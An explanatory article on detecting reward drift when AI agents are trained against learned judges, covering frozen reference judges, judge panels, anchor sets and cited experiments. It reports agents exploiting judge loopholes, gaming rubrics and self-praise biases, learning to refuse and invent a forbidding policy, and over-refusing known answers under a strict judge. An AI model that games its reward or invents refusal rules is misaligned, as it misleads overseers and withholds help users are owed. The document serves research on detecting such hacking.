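# Detecting and bounding reward drift with frozen judges and human audits

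## How an agent and its judge form a loop, and what can drift

Reward drift is the widening gap, over a training run, between the scores a learned judge gives an AI system's work and the work's real quality. It arises in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that earned high rewards. When a task has a checkable answer, as in arithmetic, a short program can supply the reward. Essays and research reports have no such answer, so developers use a judge, which is either a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer or a language model prompted to grade them. The model being trained then learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, which is good work only to the extent that the scores are accurate.

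The model in training is the *agent*, and its *policy* is the probability distribution over its outputs at a given step. A *judge* is any learned model that scores the agent's outputs, and the *training judge* is the one whose scores serve as the reward. For example, an agent might read a set of scientific papers and write a one-page summary, which the training judge scores from 0 to 1. *QUEST* (2026) describes a working system of this type, in which a language model scores both an agent's research reports and a reference report against a rubric, then compares them. In a preliminary evaluation without the reference report, about half of the agent's reports scored close to 1.

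### One turn of the loop

Each turn of the loop begins with a prompt, here a set of papers. The agent samples several summaries of them from its policy, say eight, and the judge scores each one. The training algorithm then uses the scores to update the agent's weights. Most of the recent experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which computes each summary's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the summary's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If seven summaries score 0.60 and one scores 0.90, the best one has an advantage of about +2.5 and the others about −0.35, so the update makes the best one more probable and the others less so. The cycle repeats with new prompts for hundreds or thousands of steps.

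This arithmetic discards the size of the difference. Had the eighth summary scored 0.61 instead of 0.90, its advantage would still be +2.5, so a small scoring error can affect an update as strongly as a large difference in quality. If all eight summaries tie, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

In some systems the agent's outputs also retrain the judge. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes this cycle in three repeatable steps. People compare pairs of summaries, some of them from the current agent. A reward model then learns to predict which summary people prefer, and the agent trains against that model's score. People can then compare new summaries. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) updates a critic, which writes feedback on the agent's attempts, in step with the agent. With a frozen critic, the feedback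 became less useful as the agent's mistakes changed. The usual practice is still to hold the reward model fixed while the agent trains, which gives the agent a stationary objective, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes.

### True quality and the judge–truth gap

True quality is what the people who wanted the summary would conclude about it after reading it, and the papers, with care. Training never observes it directly. People can estimate it by labelling a sample, and for some tasks an exact check can stand in for them. Write Q(y) for the true quality of an output y, Sₜ(y) for the training judge's score at step t, and Eₜ for an average over the outputs the agent produces at step t. The judge–truth gap and the drift are then:

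gap(t) = Eₜ[Sₜ(y) − Q(y)]

drift(t) = gap(t) − gap(0)

A positive gap means the judge overrates the agent's work. (The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a "proxy gap" with the opposite sign, as true reward minus proxy.) Subtracting gap(0) matters because every judge makes some errors from the start, and a constant error is not drift.

Adding and subtracting the original judge's score, S₀(y), splits drift into two parts:

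drift(t) = Eₜ[Sₜ(y) − S₀(y)] + {Eₜ[S₀(y) − Q(y)] − E₀[S₀(y) − Q(y)]}

The term before the plus sign, *judge change*, is the drift from the present judge scoring the same summaries differently from the original one. The term in braces, *exploitation*, is the drift from the agent moving towards outputs that even the original judge overrates. Suppose the judge gives the step-0 summaries an average score of 0.62 and their true quality averages 0.60, a gap of 0.02. At step 500 the averages are 0.85 and 0.66, so the gap is 0.19 and the drift is 0.17. If the original judge would give the step-500 summaries an average of 0.80, judge change accounts for 0.05 of the drift and exploitation for 0.12. True quality improved by 0.06, but the training curve shows an improvement of 0.23.

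### When the judge changes

A judge can change through retraining, but it can also change without any action by the training team. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studies products that a language model monitors after release, where the judge often runs on another company's servers. The provider may substitute a new version or edit the scoring prompt without notice, which changes the average scores on a dashboard even though the product is the same. In one of Li's experiments with a real substitution, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash made the judge more lenient. The same substitution during a training run would change the reward.

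Deliberate edits to a judge can be hard to track. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models with judge-based rewards, says a team may change the judge's prompt, rubric, model or inference settings, but acknowledges that it is impractical for experts to repeat their review after each change. It also distinguishes real differences between outputs from the variation in scores when a judge rescores the same output. That variation is noise, and becomes drift only if the average score for that output shifts.

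The effect of a judge change on the agent depends on whether it shifts all scores equally. If a new version adds 0.05 to every summary's score, GRPO removes the increase when it subtracts the group mean, so the reported score rises but the agent learns what it would have learned anyway. If the new version adds 0.05 only to summaries with bullet points, the agent will start writing bullet points.

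### When the judge stays the same

Freezing a judge's weights, prompt and settings sets the judge-change term to zero. It doesn't prevent exploitation, because the agent keeps changing and can still learn to take advantage of the judge's existing errors.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) show in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* how the agent finds those errors. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with fixed judges as the only reward. Some of these judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Such a flaw matters only if the agent produces the string and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the number of outputs per step by the rate at which the starting agent produces the pattern and by the judge's false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers with that pattern that it accepts. With 256 outputs per step, a pattern that appears 2% of the time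 and passes 60% of the time yields about three undeserved rewards per step. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest product was the first to take hold, while the pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only six.

Exploitation in these runs occurred only on hard problems, where a trick the judge accepts is often the only rewarded output in its group and so receives the +2.5. The experiment also required planting the patterns in the agent through a short round of fine-tuning, because the unmodified agent almost never produced them and showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiment therefore demonstrates the mechanism in a small model but does not estimate how often exploitation arises unprompted.

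A fixed judge can also do harm by underrating good work. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained agents to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with half a point for saying "I don't know". Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked about capitals of former states. The agent answered 12 of these correctly, but one strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. After 120 steps, the agent said "I don't know" to 98% of the former-state questions that were absent from training and whose answers it had known. When it was prevented from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused. It also refused most of the former-state questions on which the judge would have accepted its answer.

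An average can hide this damage completely. A correct answer that the judge rejects has a gap of −1, while a refusal has a gap of zero because its judge score and true score are both half a point. On these questions, the judge's scores moved closer to the true scores as the agent became less useful.

### KL divergence: how far the agent has moved

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current policy has moved from the starting one. Each output of the current agent has one probability under the current policy and another under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average, over these outputs, of the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, in units called nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical. At 1 nat, the agent's outputs are typically 2.7 times as probable as they were at the start, and at 10 nats, about 22,000 times.

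If the starting agent writes n summaries and a judge picks the best, the resulting policy diverges from the starting agent by exactly log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning has no such formula, but one can estimate the divergence from samples.

Many training set-ups subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the agent from collapsing onto a single style of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. However, KL divergence measures how far the agent has moved, not in which direction. It can be large because the agent has changed habits that don't affect the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter the agent's behaviour while adding few nats. This limits what bounds based on KL divergence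 can guarantee.

### The gold and proxy experiments

Researchers usually show exploitation by plotting scores against KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues made an early plot of this kind using human judgments. They trained agents to summarise Reddit posts under penalties of different strengths, then asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. Given a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics, an over-optimised agent began its summary "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

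Human labels were too expensive for measuring the curve precisely, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then trained an agent against a proxy and recorded both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. Neither reward model changed during a run, so the widening gap between their scores came entirely from the agent exploiting the proxy.

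Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and scores are shifted so that the starting agent scores zero. Here α reflects the early gain and β the strength of the later decline. The slope is zero at the peak, where log d = α/β − 1. Larger proxies had a smaller β and about the same α, so their peaks were higher and came at a larger d. Somewhat unexpectedly, a larger agent peaked at almost the same d as a smaller one.

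Later experiments copy this design largely because of the number of labels it supplies. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) scored agents on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps of a 6,000-step run, over four rounds of judge retraining and, for most methods, eight random seeds. That comes to roughly 1.3 million gold scores for each of those methods. The human dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released holds about 65,000 comparisons and took thousands of hours to label. A gold model also applies the same standard to the labels that train the proxy and the scores that test the agent.

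A simulated human leaves out the disagreement between real people. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, whereas Gao's gold model always labeled the output it scored higher as preferred. A simulated human also omits the difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model may also share errors with the proxies, in which case the gap between their scores understates how much the proxies are being exploited.

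Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of actively manipulating a judge. Four years later, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with the language model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. When the training judge gave a score without reasoning first, most agents reached its maximum score of 9 while their gold scores fell, as in the earlier study. Larger judges only delayed this. When the training judge had learned to reason from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning, gold scores climbed throughout. The researchers then read the outputs and found that an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had learned to refuse the request, invent a policy that forbade it, and append a note praising the refusal. The gold judge rewarded this even after they rewrote its instructions to forbid it. In such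 a run the gold score itself has drifted, which the researchers discovered only by reading the outputs.

### Where measurements attach

Each part of the loop offers a place to take a reading, and the readings respond to different things.

| Where in the loop | What to record | Effect of judge change | Effect of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's policy | KL divergence from the start | Indirect only | Rises, as it does with real improvement |
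| Training judge on current outputs | Average score, spread, ties | Moves | Rises, as it does with real improvement |
| Training judge on stored items with human labels | Difference between score and label | Moves | None while the judge is fixed |
| A second judge on current outputs | Difference from the training judge | Moves | Moves only where the second judge lacks the flaw |
| People or exact checks on current outputs | The judge–truth gap | Moves | Moves |

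A *reference judge* is a second judge that plays no part in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for example, used smaller models to supply the reward and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B only for evaluation. For the last row, Lyu and colleagues ran a hidden answer-checker on the agent's outputs every 10 steps and counted only the rise in accepted wrong answers since step 0.

To recover the split in the earlier example, a team needs both human labels for the step-500 summaries, which average 0.66, and the original judge's scores for them, which average 0.80. The labels alone would show the drift of 0.17 but not its source, while the original judge's scores alone would show the judge change of 0.05 but miss the larger part of the drift. The team can get those scores only if someone has kept a working copy of the original judge, with its prompt and settings, since the first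 day of training.

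## Re-scoring the agent's outputs with a frozen reference judge

A team that keeps a working copy of the original judge can use it as a frozen reference to score new outputs by the old standard. The agent answers the same prompts at regular intervals, the reference judge scores the answers, and the team checks whether those scores diverge from the training judge's. The check needs no human labels, so the team can repeat it every few dozen training steps.

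### The procedure

Before training begins, the team sets aside some prompts and saves the starting agent's answers to them. It also stores the reference judge's weights, prompt and sampling settings, since these determine its scores. The sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how random the judge's text is. Every N steps, the current agent answers the same prompts, both judges score the answers, and the team plots the training judge's average score minus the reference judge's. The two main studies described below used intervals of 20 and 25 steps.

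*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) recommends keeping the agent's answers, the judge's inputs and verdicts, and checksums of the model files (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed). *ChainCheck* (2026) reports that a frozen judge's scores changed when the same records were batched differently. The scoring software sorted records by length before batching them, so adding new records rearranged the old ones. Of the 8,856 affected scores, 82.7% stayed identical to the last bit, but one moved by nearly one point.

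Sampling adds more noise. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-using agents, re-running a judge on the same input at a temperature of 0.7 flipped 6–9% of its verdicts but left its overall accuracy stable. The average is therefore more reliable than any single verdict, but still uncertain. In *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026), a study of job search, an expensive reference judge's average over 1,000 outputs had a margin of error of about ±0.03. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reaching ±0.01 would take about 9,000 outputs.

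### A copy of the starting judge or a stronger panel

If the reference is a frozen copy of the starting judge, any difference between the two scores comes from changes to the training judge. This comparison is useful when the team retrains the judge or another company hosts it. But if the training judge is also frozen, the two are the same model, and the difference stays at zero, apart from noise, however badly the agent is exploiting them.

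A panel of stronger judges from other model families can reveal exploitation, because its members may lack the training judge's flaws. As with the judge–truth gap, only the change since step 0 counts. A panel costs more, and its members may make the same mistakes. In *OSReward*, the best judges tended to fail on the same hard cases, and a majority vote of three beat the best single judge by only about a point.

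### Dividing a rise between the judge and the outputs

Suppose a team retrains its judge during a run. It has kept the old judge and the old outputs, so it can fill in four averages:

| | Old outputs | New outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| New judge | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The training curve rises from 0.60 to 0.82, a gain of 0.22. Of that gain, 0.06 comes from the change in judge, since the new judge scores the old outputs that much higher than the old judge does. Another 0.10 comes from the change in outputs, since the old judge scores the new outputs that much higher than the old ones. The remaining 0.06 is an interaction between the two changes, because the new judge scores 0.06 higher than the old judge on the old outputs but 0.12 higher on the new ones.

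A change in the agent's formatting could produce these numbers. Suppose the new judge adds 0.12 to any summary with bullet points, and half of the old summaries and all of the new ones have them. This bonus then averages 0.06 on the old set and 0.12 on the new. The formula in the previous section measures judge change on current outputs, so it would count the whole 0.12 as judge change. Reporting the interaction separately shows how much of the increase depends on the agent's shift towards outputs that the new judge scores more highly.

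That movement may be an improvement, since a judge retrained on recent outputs may recognise good work that the old one missed. But the retrained judge may also have become worse at scoring the old outputs, in which case the 0.06 in the first column is partly error. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) warns that moving a judge from strong responses to weak ones can greatly affect its performance.

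The 0.10 combines real improvement with exploitation of flaws that the old judge had from the start, so it doesn't prove that the work improved. In the previous section's example, exploitation made up two thirds of the rise in the original judge's average. The new outputs may also be unlike any that the team tested the old judge on. To separate improvement from exploitation, the team needs human labels or a judge without the same flaws.

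### Measuring exploitation with a panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used such a panel to compare a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that the judge marks as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics with the same instructions but never supplied the reward.

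Their main measure looks only at criteria for which the agent has just begun to receive credit:

exploitation rate(t) = Σ w·N(t)·J(t) / Σ w·N(t)

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt, and w is the criterion's weight. N(t) is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. J(t) is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion. If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count as exploited.

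The researchers computed this rate on 300 test prompts in each field. Under the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. In those runs, the panel's scores improved much less than the training judge's and then levelled off. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed within 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. For agents with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weak medical judge, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

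Because the rate is a share of new credits, it could rise even if the total amount of exploitation did not. As an agent runs out of real improvements, it earns fewer new credits, and random changes in the judge's verdicts can make up a larger share of them.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, is a check that doesn't depend on new credits. Every 50 steps, the researchers tested both medical agents on 1,000 of its examples, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The agent trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The agent trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. The weak judge's damage therefore showed up on a measure outside the training rubrics, although a model still did the grading.

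Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field. They scored each judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on "pass" and "fail" verdicts and has a maximum of 100. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, so it agreed with experts about as well as the panel did. When it and the panel disagree, as they did on 15–28% of new credits, the panel may be wrong. The researchers regard their rates as lower bounds because they require a unanimous rejection, but that holds only if those rejections are correct. The comparison with experts also used answers from GPT-4 models rather than from agents trained against a judge.

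Across the four runs, the researchers classified 53,447 undeserved credits. In 36% of them the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, in 35% it treated something unstated as stated, and in 29% it accepted something related but imprecise. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in almost the same proportions for both. The panel also relies on the rubric, so its measure shares any fault in the rubric. Judges working without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers even to those of the agent trained with the strong judge.

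### The self-internalization gap

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a measure that needs only the agent and the rubrics. It compares how the agent answers when it can see the rubric with how it answers when it can't:

1. Put the rubric in the agent's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. For each answer, compute the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word) that the agent assigns with the rubric visible.
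3. Compute the same average for the same answer with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it, then average over all the answers.

The result is the *self-internalization gap*. If the tokens of an answer have an average log-probability of −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, that answer contributes −0.3. The negative of the gap estimates the per-token KL divergence between answering with the rubric and answering without it. The gap approaches zero as the agent learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

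In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. That alone is modest evidence, because any two curves that climb and then flatten will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is stronger evidence, since the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the final checkpoint. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score peaked together for the agents with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the gap peaked 75 steps early for the largest agent. Stopping at the gap's peak would have been slightly better than stopping at the training judge's peak, because it would have lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score instead of 0.45–1.81%.

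The gap could also have closed because the answers written with the rubric deteriorated to the level of the ordinary ones. The researchers had the panel grade the answers written with the rubric throughout the weak-judge runs, and the scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, well above those of the agent's ordinary answers. Longer answers didn't explain the result either, since length grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

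The method requires a written rubric and access to the agent's probabilities. It also treats the rubric as the goal, so an agent that perfectly absorbed a bad rubric would have a gap of zero.

### Why a constant bias cannot widen the gap

A reference judge doesn't have to be accurate for its disagreement with the training judge to be useful. Let Q(t) be the average true quality of the agent's outputs at step t, and let a(t) and b(t) be the average errors of the training judge and the reference judge on those outputs. Then:

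training score − reference score = [Q(t) + a(t)] − [Q(t) + b(t)] = a(t) − b(t)

Subtracting the reference judge's score from the training judge's score for the same output cancels the output's true quality and leaves the difference between the judges' errors. If the training judge always scores 0.10 too high and the reference always scores 0.05 too low, the difference is 0.15 at every step, whether the agent improves or deteriorates. When the average difference widens, at least one judge's average error must have changed.

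A widening gap between the two scores may still be harmless. If a strict reference judge awarded half as many points as the training judge for the same improvement, the gap would widen as the agent genuinely improved, but both scores would rise. If the reference score falls while the training score rises, either the agent is exploiting the training judge or the reference judge has begun to underrate the agent's work.

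Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed this ambiguity by building the flaw into the training score themselves. They took a clean judge's score and added 0.5 whenever an output had a chosen feature, such as praise of itself. The difference between the two average scores was therefore exactly half the share of outputs with that feature. On one set of instruction-following tasks, the model began exploiting a bias towards certain words around step 116 and a bias towards self-praise around step 478. A comparison only at step 100 would have missed both. In two of their eight settings, exploitation never appeared. No real reference judge can be expected to isolate a flaw this exactly, because it would have to match the training judge in everything else.

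### Two judges during training, and Rubric Dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the comparison to ordinary training runs. They trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to questions from other benchmarks. Sonnet cost about 20 times as much, so it was too expensive to score every training output but affordable for periodic checks. The researchers also tracked the *overclaim fraction*, the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the reference judge rejects.

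In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, both scores rose until about step 240, when the reference score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak. This pattern could also appear if the reference judge's errors changed with the outputs, so the researchers examined the answers. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit.

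Rubric Dropout, the proposed remedy, hides a random subset of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is hidden. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 0.4 on the full rubric. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion, while the second gets 0.1 from each of four. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both leads average 0.2, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the second 0.1. The agent therefore gets a less consistent signal from the trick than from broad improvement. The researchers offer this explanation as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

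Dropping about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter agent's average reference score over steps 400–600 from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. Peak scores changed little, so the benefit came mainly from a slower decline. Even with dropout, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

The medical gains are uncertain because nearly every configuration had only one run. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter medical agent, which scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another with half the criteria dropped, against 23.2% without dropout. The three-point gain therefore appeared in only one of the two runs. The seven-point science gain is more credible because it is more than twice as large.

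### When the reference belongs to someone else

Most of the reference judges in these studies run on their providers' servers, so a team can save a model's name but not its weights. Some names are aliases that a provider can redirect to a new version. A dated version is safer than an alias, but Zhang and Yang (2026) caution in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* that even this doesn't guarantee fixed weights. As an inexpensive precaution, the judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) re-scored the same 12 essays at temperature zero at the start of data collection, when the day changed, and at the end.

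Providers also retire hosted models, and requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI has given three months' notice that it will shut down GPT-4o-mini, the weak training judge of Mahmoud and colleagues and the only one in *Rubric Dropout*, on 14 January 2027. GPT-4.1, the HealthBench grader, will shut down the same day. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and says that Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 will remain available until at least February 2027. *CARE-MH* (2026) could not fully reproduce an earlier mental-health benchmark because the benchmark's hosted judges were no longer available. Providers can remove sampling settings too. Newer Claude models accept only the default temperature, so a team that switches to one can't keep a temperature of zero.

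Replacing a reference judge during a run can create a false trend. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4, one of the judges on Mahmoud's panel, with GPT-5.5, scores on a pool of research proposals fell by 0.73 standard deviations. On a training plot, this would look like a sudden loss of quality. Subtracting a constant may not correct the shift, because its size and direction can vary with the quality of the work. Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, but the strongest third 0.43 higher. It would therefore exaggerate the progress of an agent whose work improved from weak to strong.

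A team with advance notice can have both references score saved outputs from several points early and late in the run to see whether the difference between their scores is constant. A team can avoid the problem by choosing a reference with downloadable weights and storing the files itself. One such model, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the medical and science experts about as well as the hosted panel did. The same model can't also be the training judge, because the reference would then share all of the training judge's flaws.

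## Re-scoring a fixed set of human-labelled items with the current judge

An anchor set is a fixed collection of human-labelled items that the current judge re-scores at intervals during a run. The items never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. An anchor set requires only the scores the original judge gave on the first day, so it remains useful after a provider retires that model, whereas comparing scores with a frozen reference requires a working copy of the original judge.

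### The gap between judge and label

In *Who Drifted*, Li sets out the procedure for a company that monitors a released product:

1. Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside k items that people have scored on a scale from 0 to 1, and uses them for nothing else.
2. The starting judge scores all k items. The average of its scores minus the human labels is the baseline gap.
3. During monitoring, the current judge regularly scores an anchor drawn at random. Li's main set-up has 200 anchors and scores one for every five product outputs.
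4. A sequential test compares the new gaps with the baseline and raises an alarm if they shift.

A team training an agent can instead re-score the whole set at each checkpoint. If aᵢ is an anchor and h(aᵢ) its label, then:

anchor gap(t) = (1/k) Σ [Sₜ(aᵢ) − h(aᵢ)]

anchor gap(t) − anchor gap(0) = (1/k) Σ [Sₜ(aᵢ) − S₀(aᵢ)]

The labels cancel in the second line, so a team could detect a judge change without them, but it needs them to tell whether the change was an improvement. A shift of +0.05 removes the bias of a judge that started 0.05 below the labels on average, but doubles the bias of one that started 0.05 above them. A newer judge isn't necessarily better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax, and found a robust gain at only one step, from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to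 the 4-billion-parameter one.

At the prices Li reports, re-scoring 200 anchors costs about 31 cents, so most of the expense lies in the labels.

### Why only the judge can move the gap

The items and their human labels are fixed, and the agent's new outputs are not used. If the gap between the judge's scores and the labels shifts by more than sampling noise, that points to a change in the judge's weights, prompt, settings or serving software.

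For the same reason, the gap cannot reveal exploitation of an unchanged judge. In the first section's example, an anchor set would detect the 0.05 due to judge change but none of the 0.12 due to exploitation.

An anchor set can also underestimate judge change, because it measures the change only on its own items. The judge from the previous section adds 0.12 for bullet points. If half the anchor summaries have bullet points, their average score would rise by only 0.06, even if every new summary had them and scored 0.12 higher.

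*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) measured how much a fixed judge's errors can vary between agents. Three judges assessed code that 35 agents had written to fix 250 software issues, and the software's own tests determined which fixes worked. GPT-6 Sol, the strictest judge, accepted 2% of one agent's failed fixes and 69% of another's. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21–26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Re-scoring an anchor set would not have revealed these differences, because the judges never changed. The agents were separate public systems, not stages of one training run, so the experiment doesn't show how fast such errors grow during training.

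A team also cannot safely use labels for an old agent's outputs to correct a new agent's scores. When Jiapeng Li adjusted each new version's scores using the judge's error rates on the previous version, the average error in the estimated difference between versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

The term "judge drift" can cause confusion here because *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a fixed judge that agrees less with people as the items change. An anchor set cannot detect this kind of drift because its items stay the same.

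### How far two real changes moved the scores

Li tested two judge changes on nearly 1,500 items each from HelpSteer2, which contains replies from AI assistants, and TL;DR, which contains the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' work. The first change, mentioned earlier, replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The second kept the same model but used a stricter prompt, with instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when unsure between two. The table gives the average score shift on a 0–1 scale and the share of items whose scores stayed exactly the same.

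| Dataset and criterion | New model: shift | Same score | Stricter prompt: shift | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2: helpfulness | +0.064 | 64% | −0.152 | 45% |
| HelpSteer2: correctness | −0.008 | 70% | −0.120 | 55% |
| HelpSteer2: coherence | +0.022 | 83% | −0.092 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2: complexity | +0.050 | 73% | −0.043 | 78% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity | +0.072 | 63% | +0.025 | 71% |
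| TL;DR: overall | +0.048 | 70% | −0.230 | 26% |
| TL;DR: accuracy | +0.031 | 84% | −0.097 | 66% |
| TL;DR: coverage | +0.071 | 66% | −0.193 | 32% |
| TL;DR: coherence | +0.037 | 79% | −0.134 | 51% |

The new model raised most averages slightly, by up to about 0.07. The stricter prompt had a larger effect, especially on the summaries. Individual scores changed far more than the averages. On correctness, the new model gave 30% of the replies a different score, but the average moved by less than 0.01 because the increases and decreases almost cancelled out. Some of these differences may be noise that would also appear if the same judge scored the items twice.

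Other replacements have moved scores further in both directions. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of older and newer models on Brazilian school essays marked out of 1,000. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.5 raised the average score by 45 points, and replacing 4.5 with 4.6 lowered it by 133. The smallest of the five shifts was 19 points. A team therefore can't predict the next change from the last one, even within a model family.

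### Choosing the items

The anchors should come from the task the agent is learning, because a judge can fail on one task and work on another. When Zhang and Yang replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2, the new version gave 93% of research proposals the same score. On code reviews it became more lenient but still distinguished good from bad, so an anchor set of code reviews would not have revealed the failure on proposals.

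The set should cover the task's main topics and the full range of quality, because scores already at the top or bottom of the scale can't move further if the judge becomes more lenient or stricter. Zhang and Yang used 48 anchors: 12 clean proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 natural ones. A deliberate mixture like this helps to detect a change but may misstate its size. Replacing Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 lowered scores by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.11 on a larger pool of proposals. The GPT-5.5 replacement described earlier lowered them by 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the larger pool.

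Items on which the human raters disagree are worth keeping, even though their labels look unreliable, because a judge's standards matter most in borderline cases. An instruction to choose the lower score when torn has little effect on an obvious success or failure, so a set of clear cases could miss much of a change in the judge's standards.

A team can keep ambiguous items in the set without treating one opinion as the truth by having several people rate each item and storing every rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that many items have more than one reasonable rating, which a single label conceals. If a judge's score for an item moves from 0.50 to 0.75, the new score may still be within the range of the human ratings, or it may be outside it. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a monitoring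 system that widens the acceptable range for a judge when human raters disagree more.

The anchors must also stay out of training. If a team retrains its judge on them, the judge can learn their labels, and the gap will shrink on the anchors but not elsewhere. The same can happen without retraining. Kleinkop and colleagues repeatedly rewrite a judge's prompt to fit recent human feedback, and some of their methods insert labelled examples into it. A team using such a system would have to keep the anchors out of the feedback pool.

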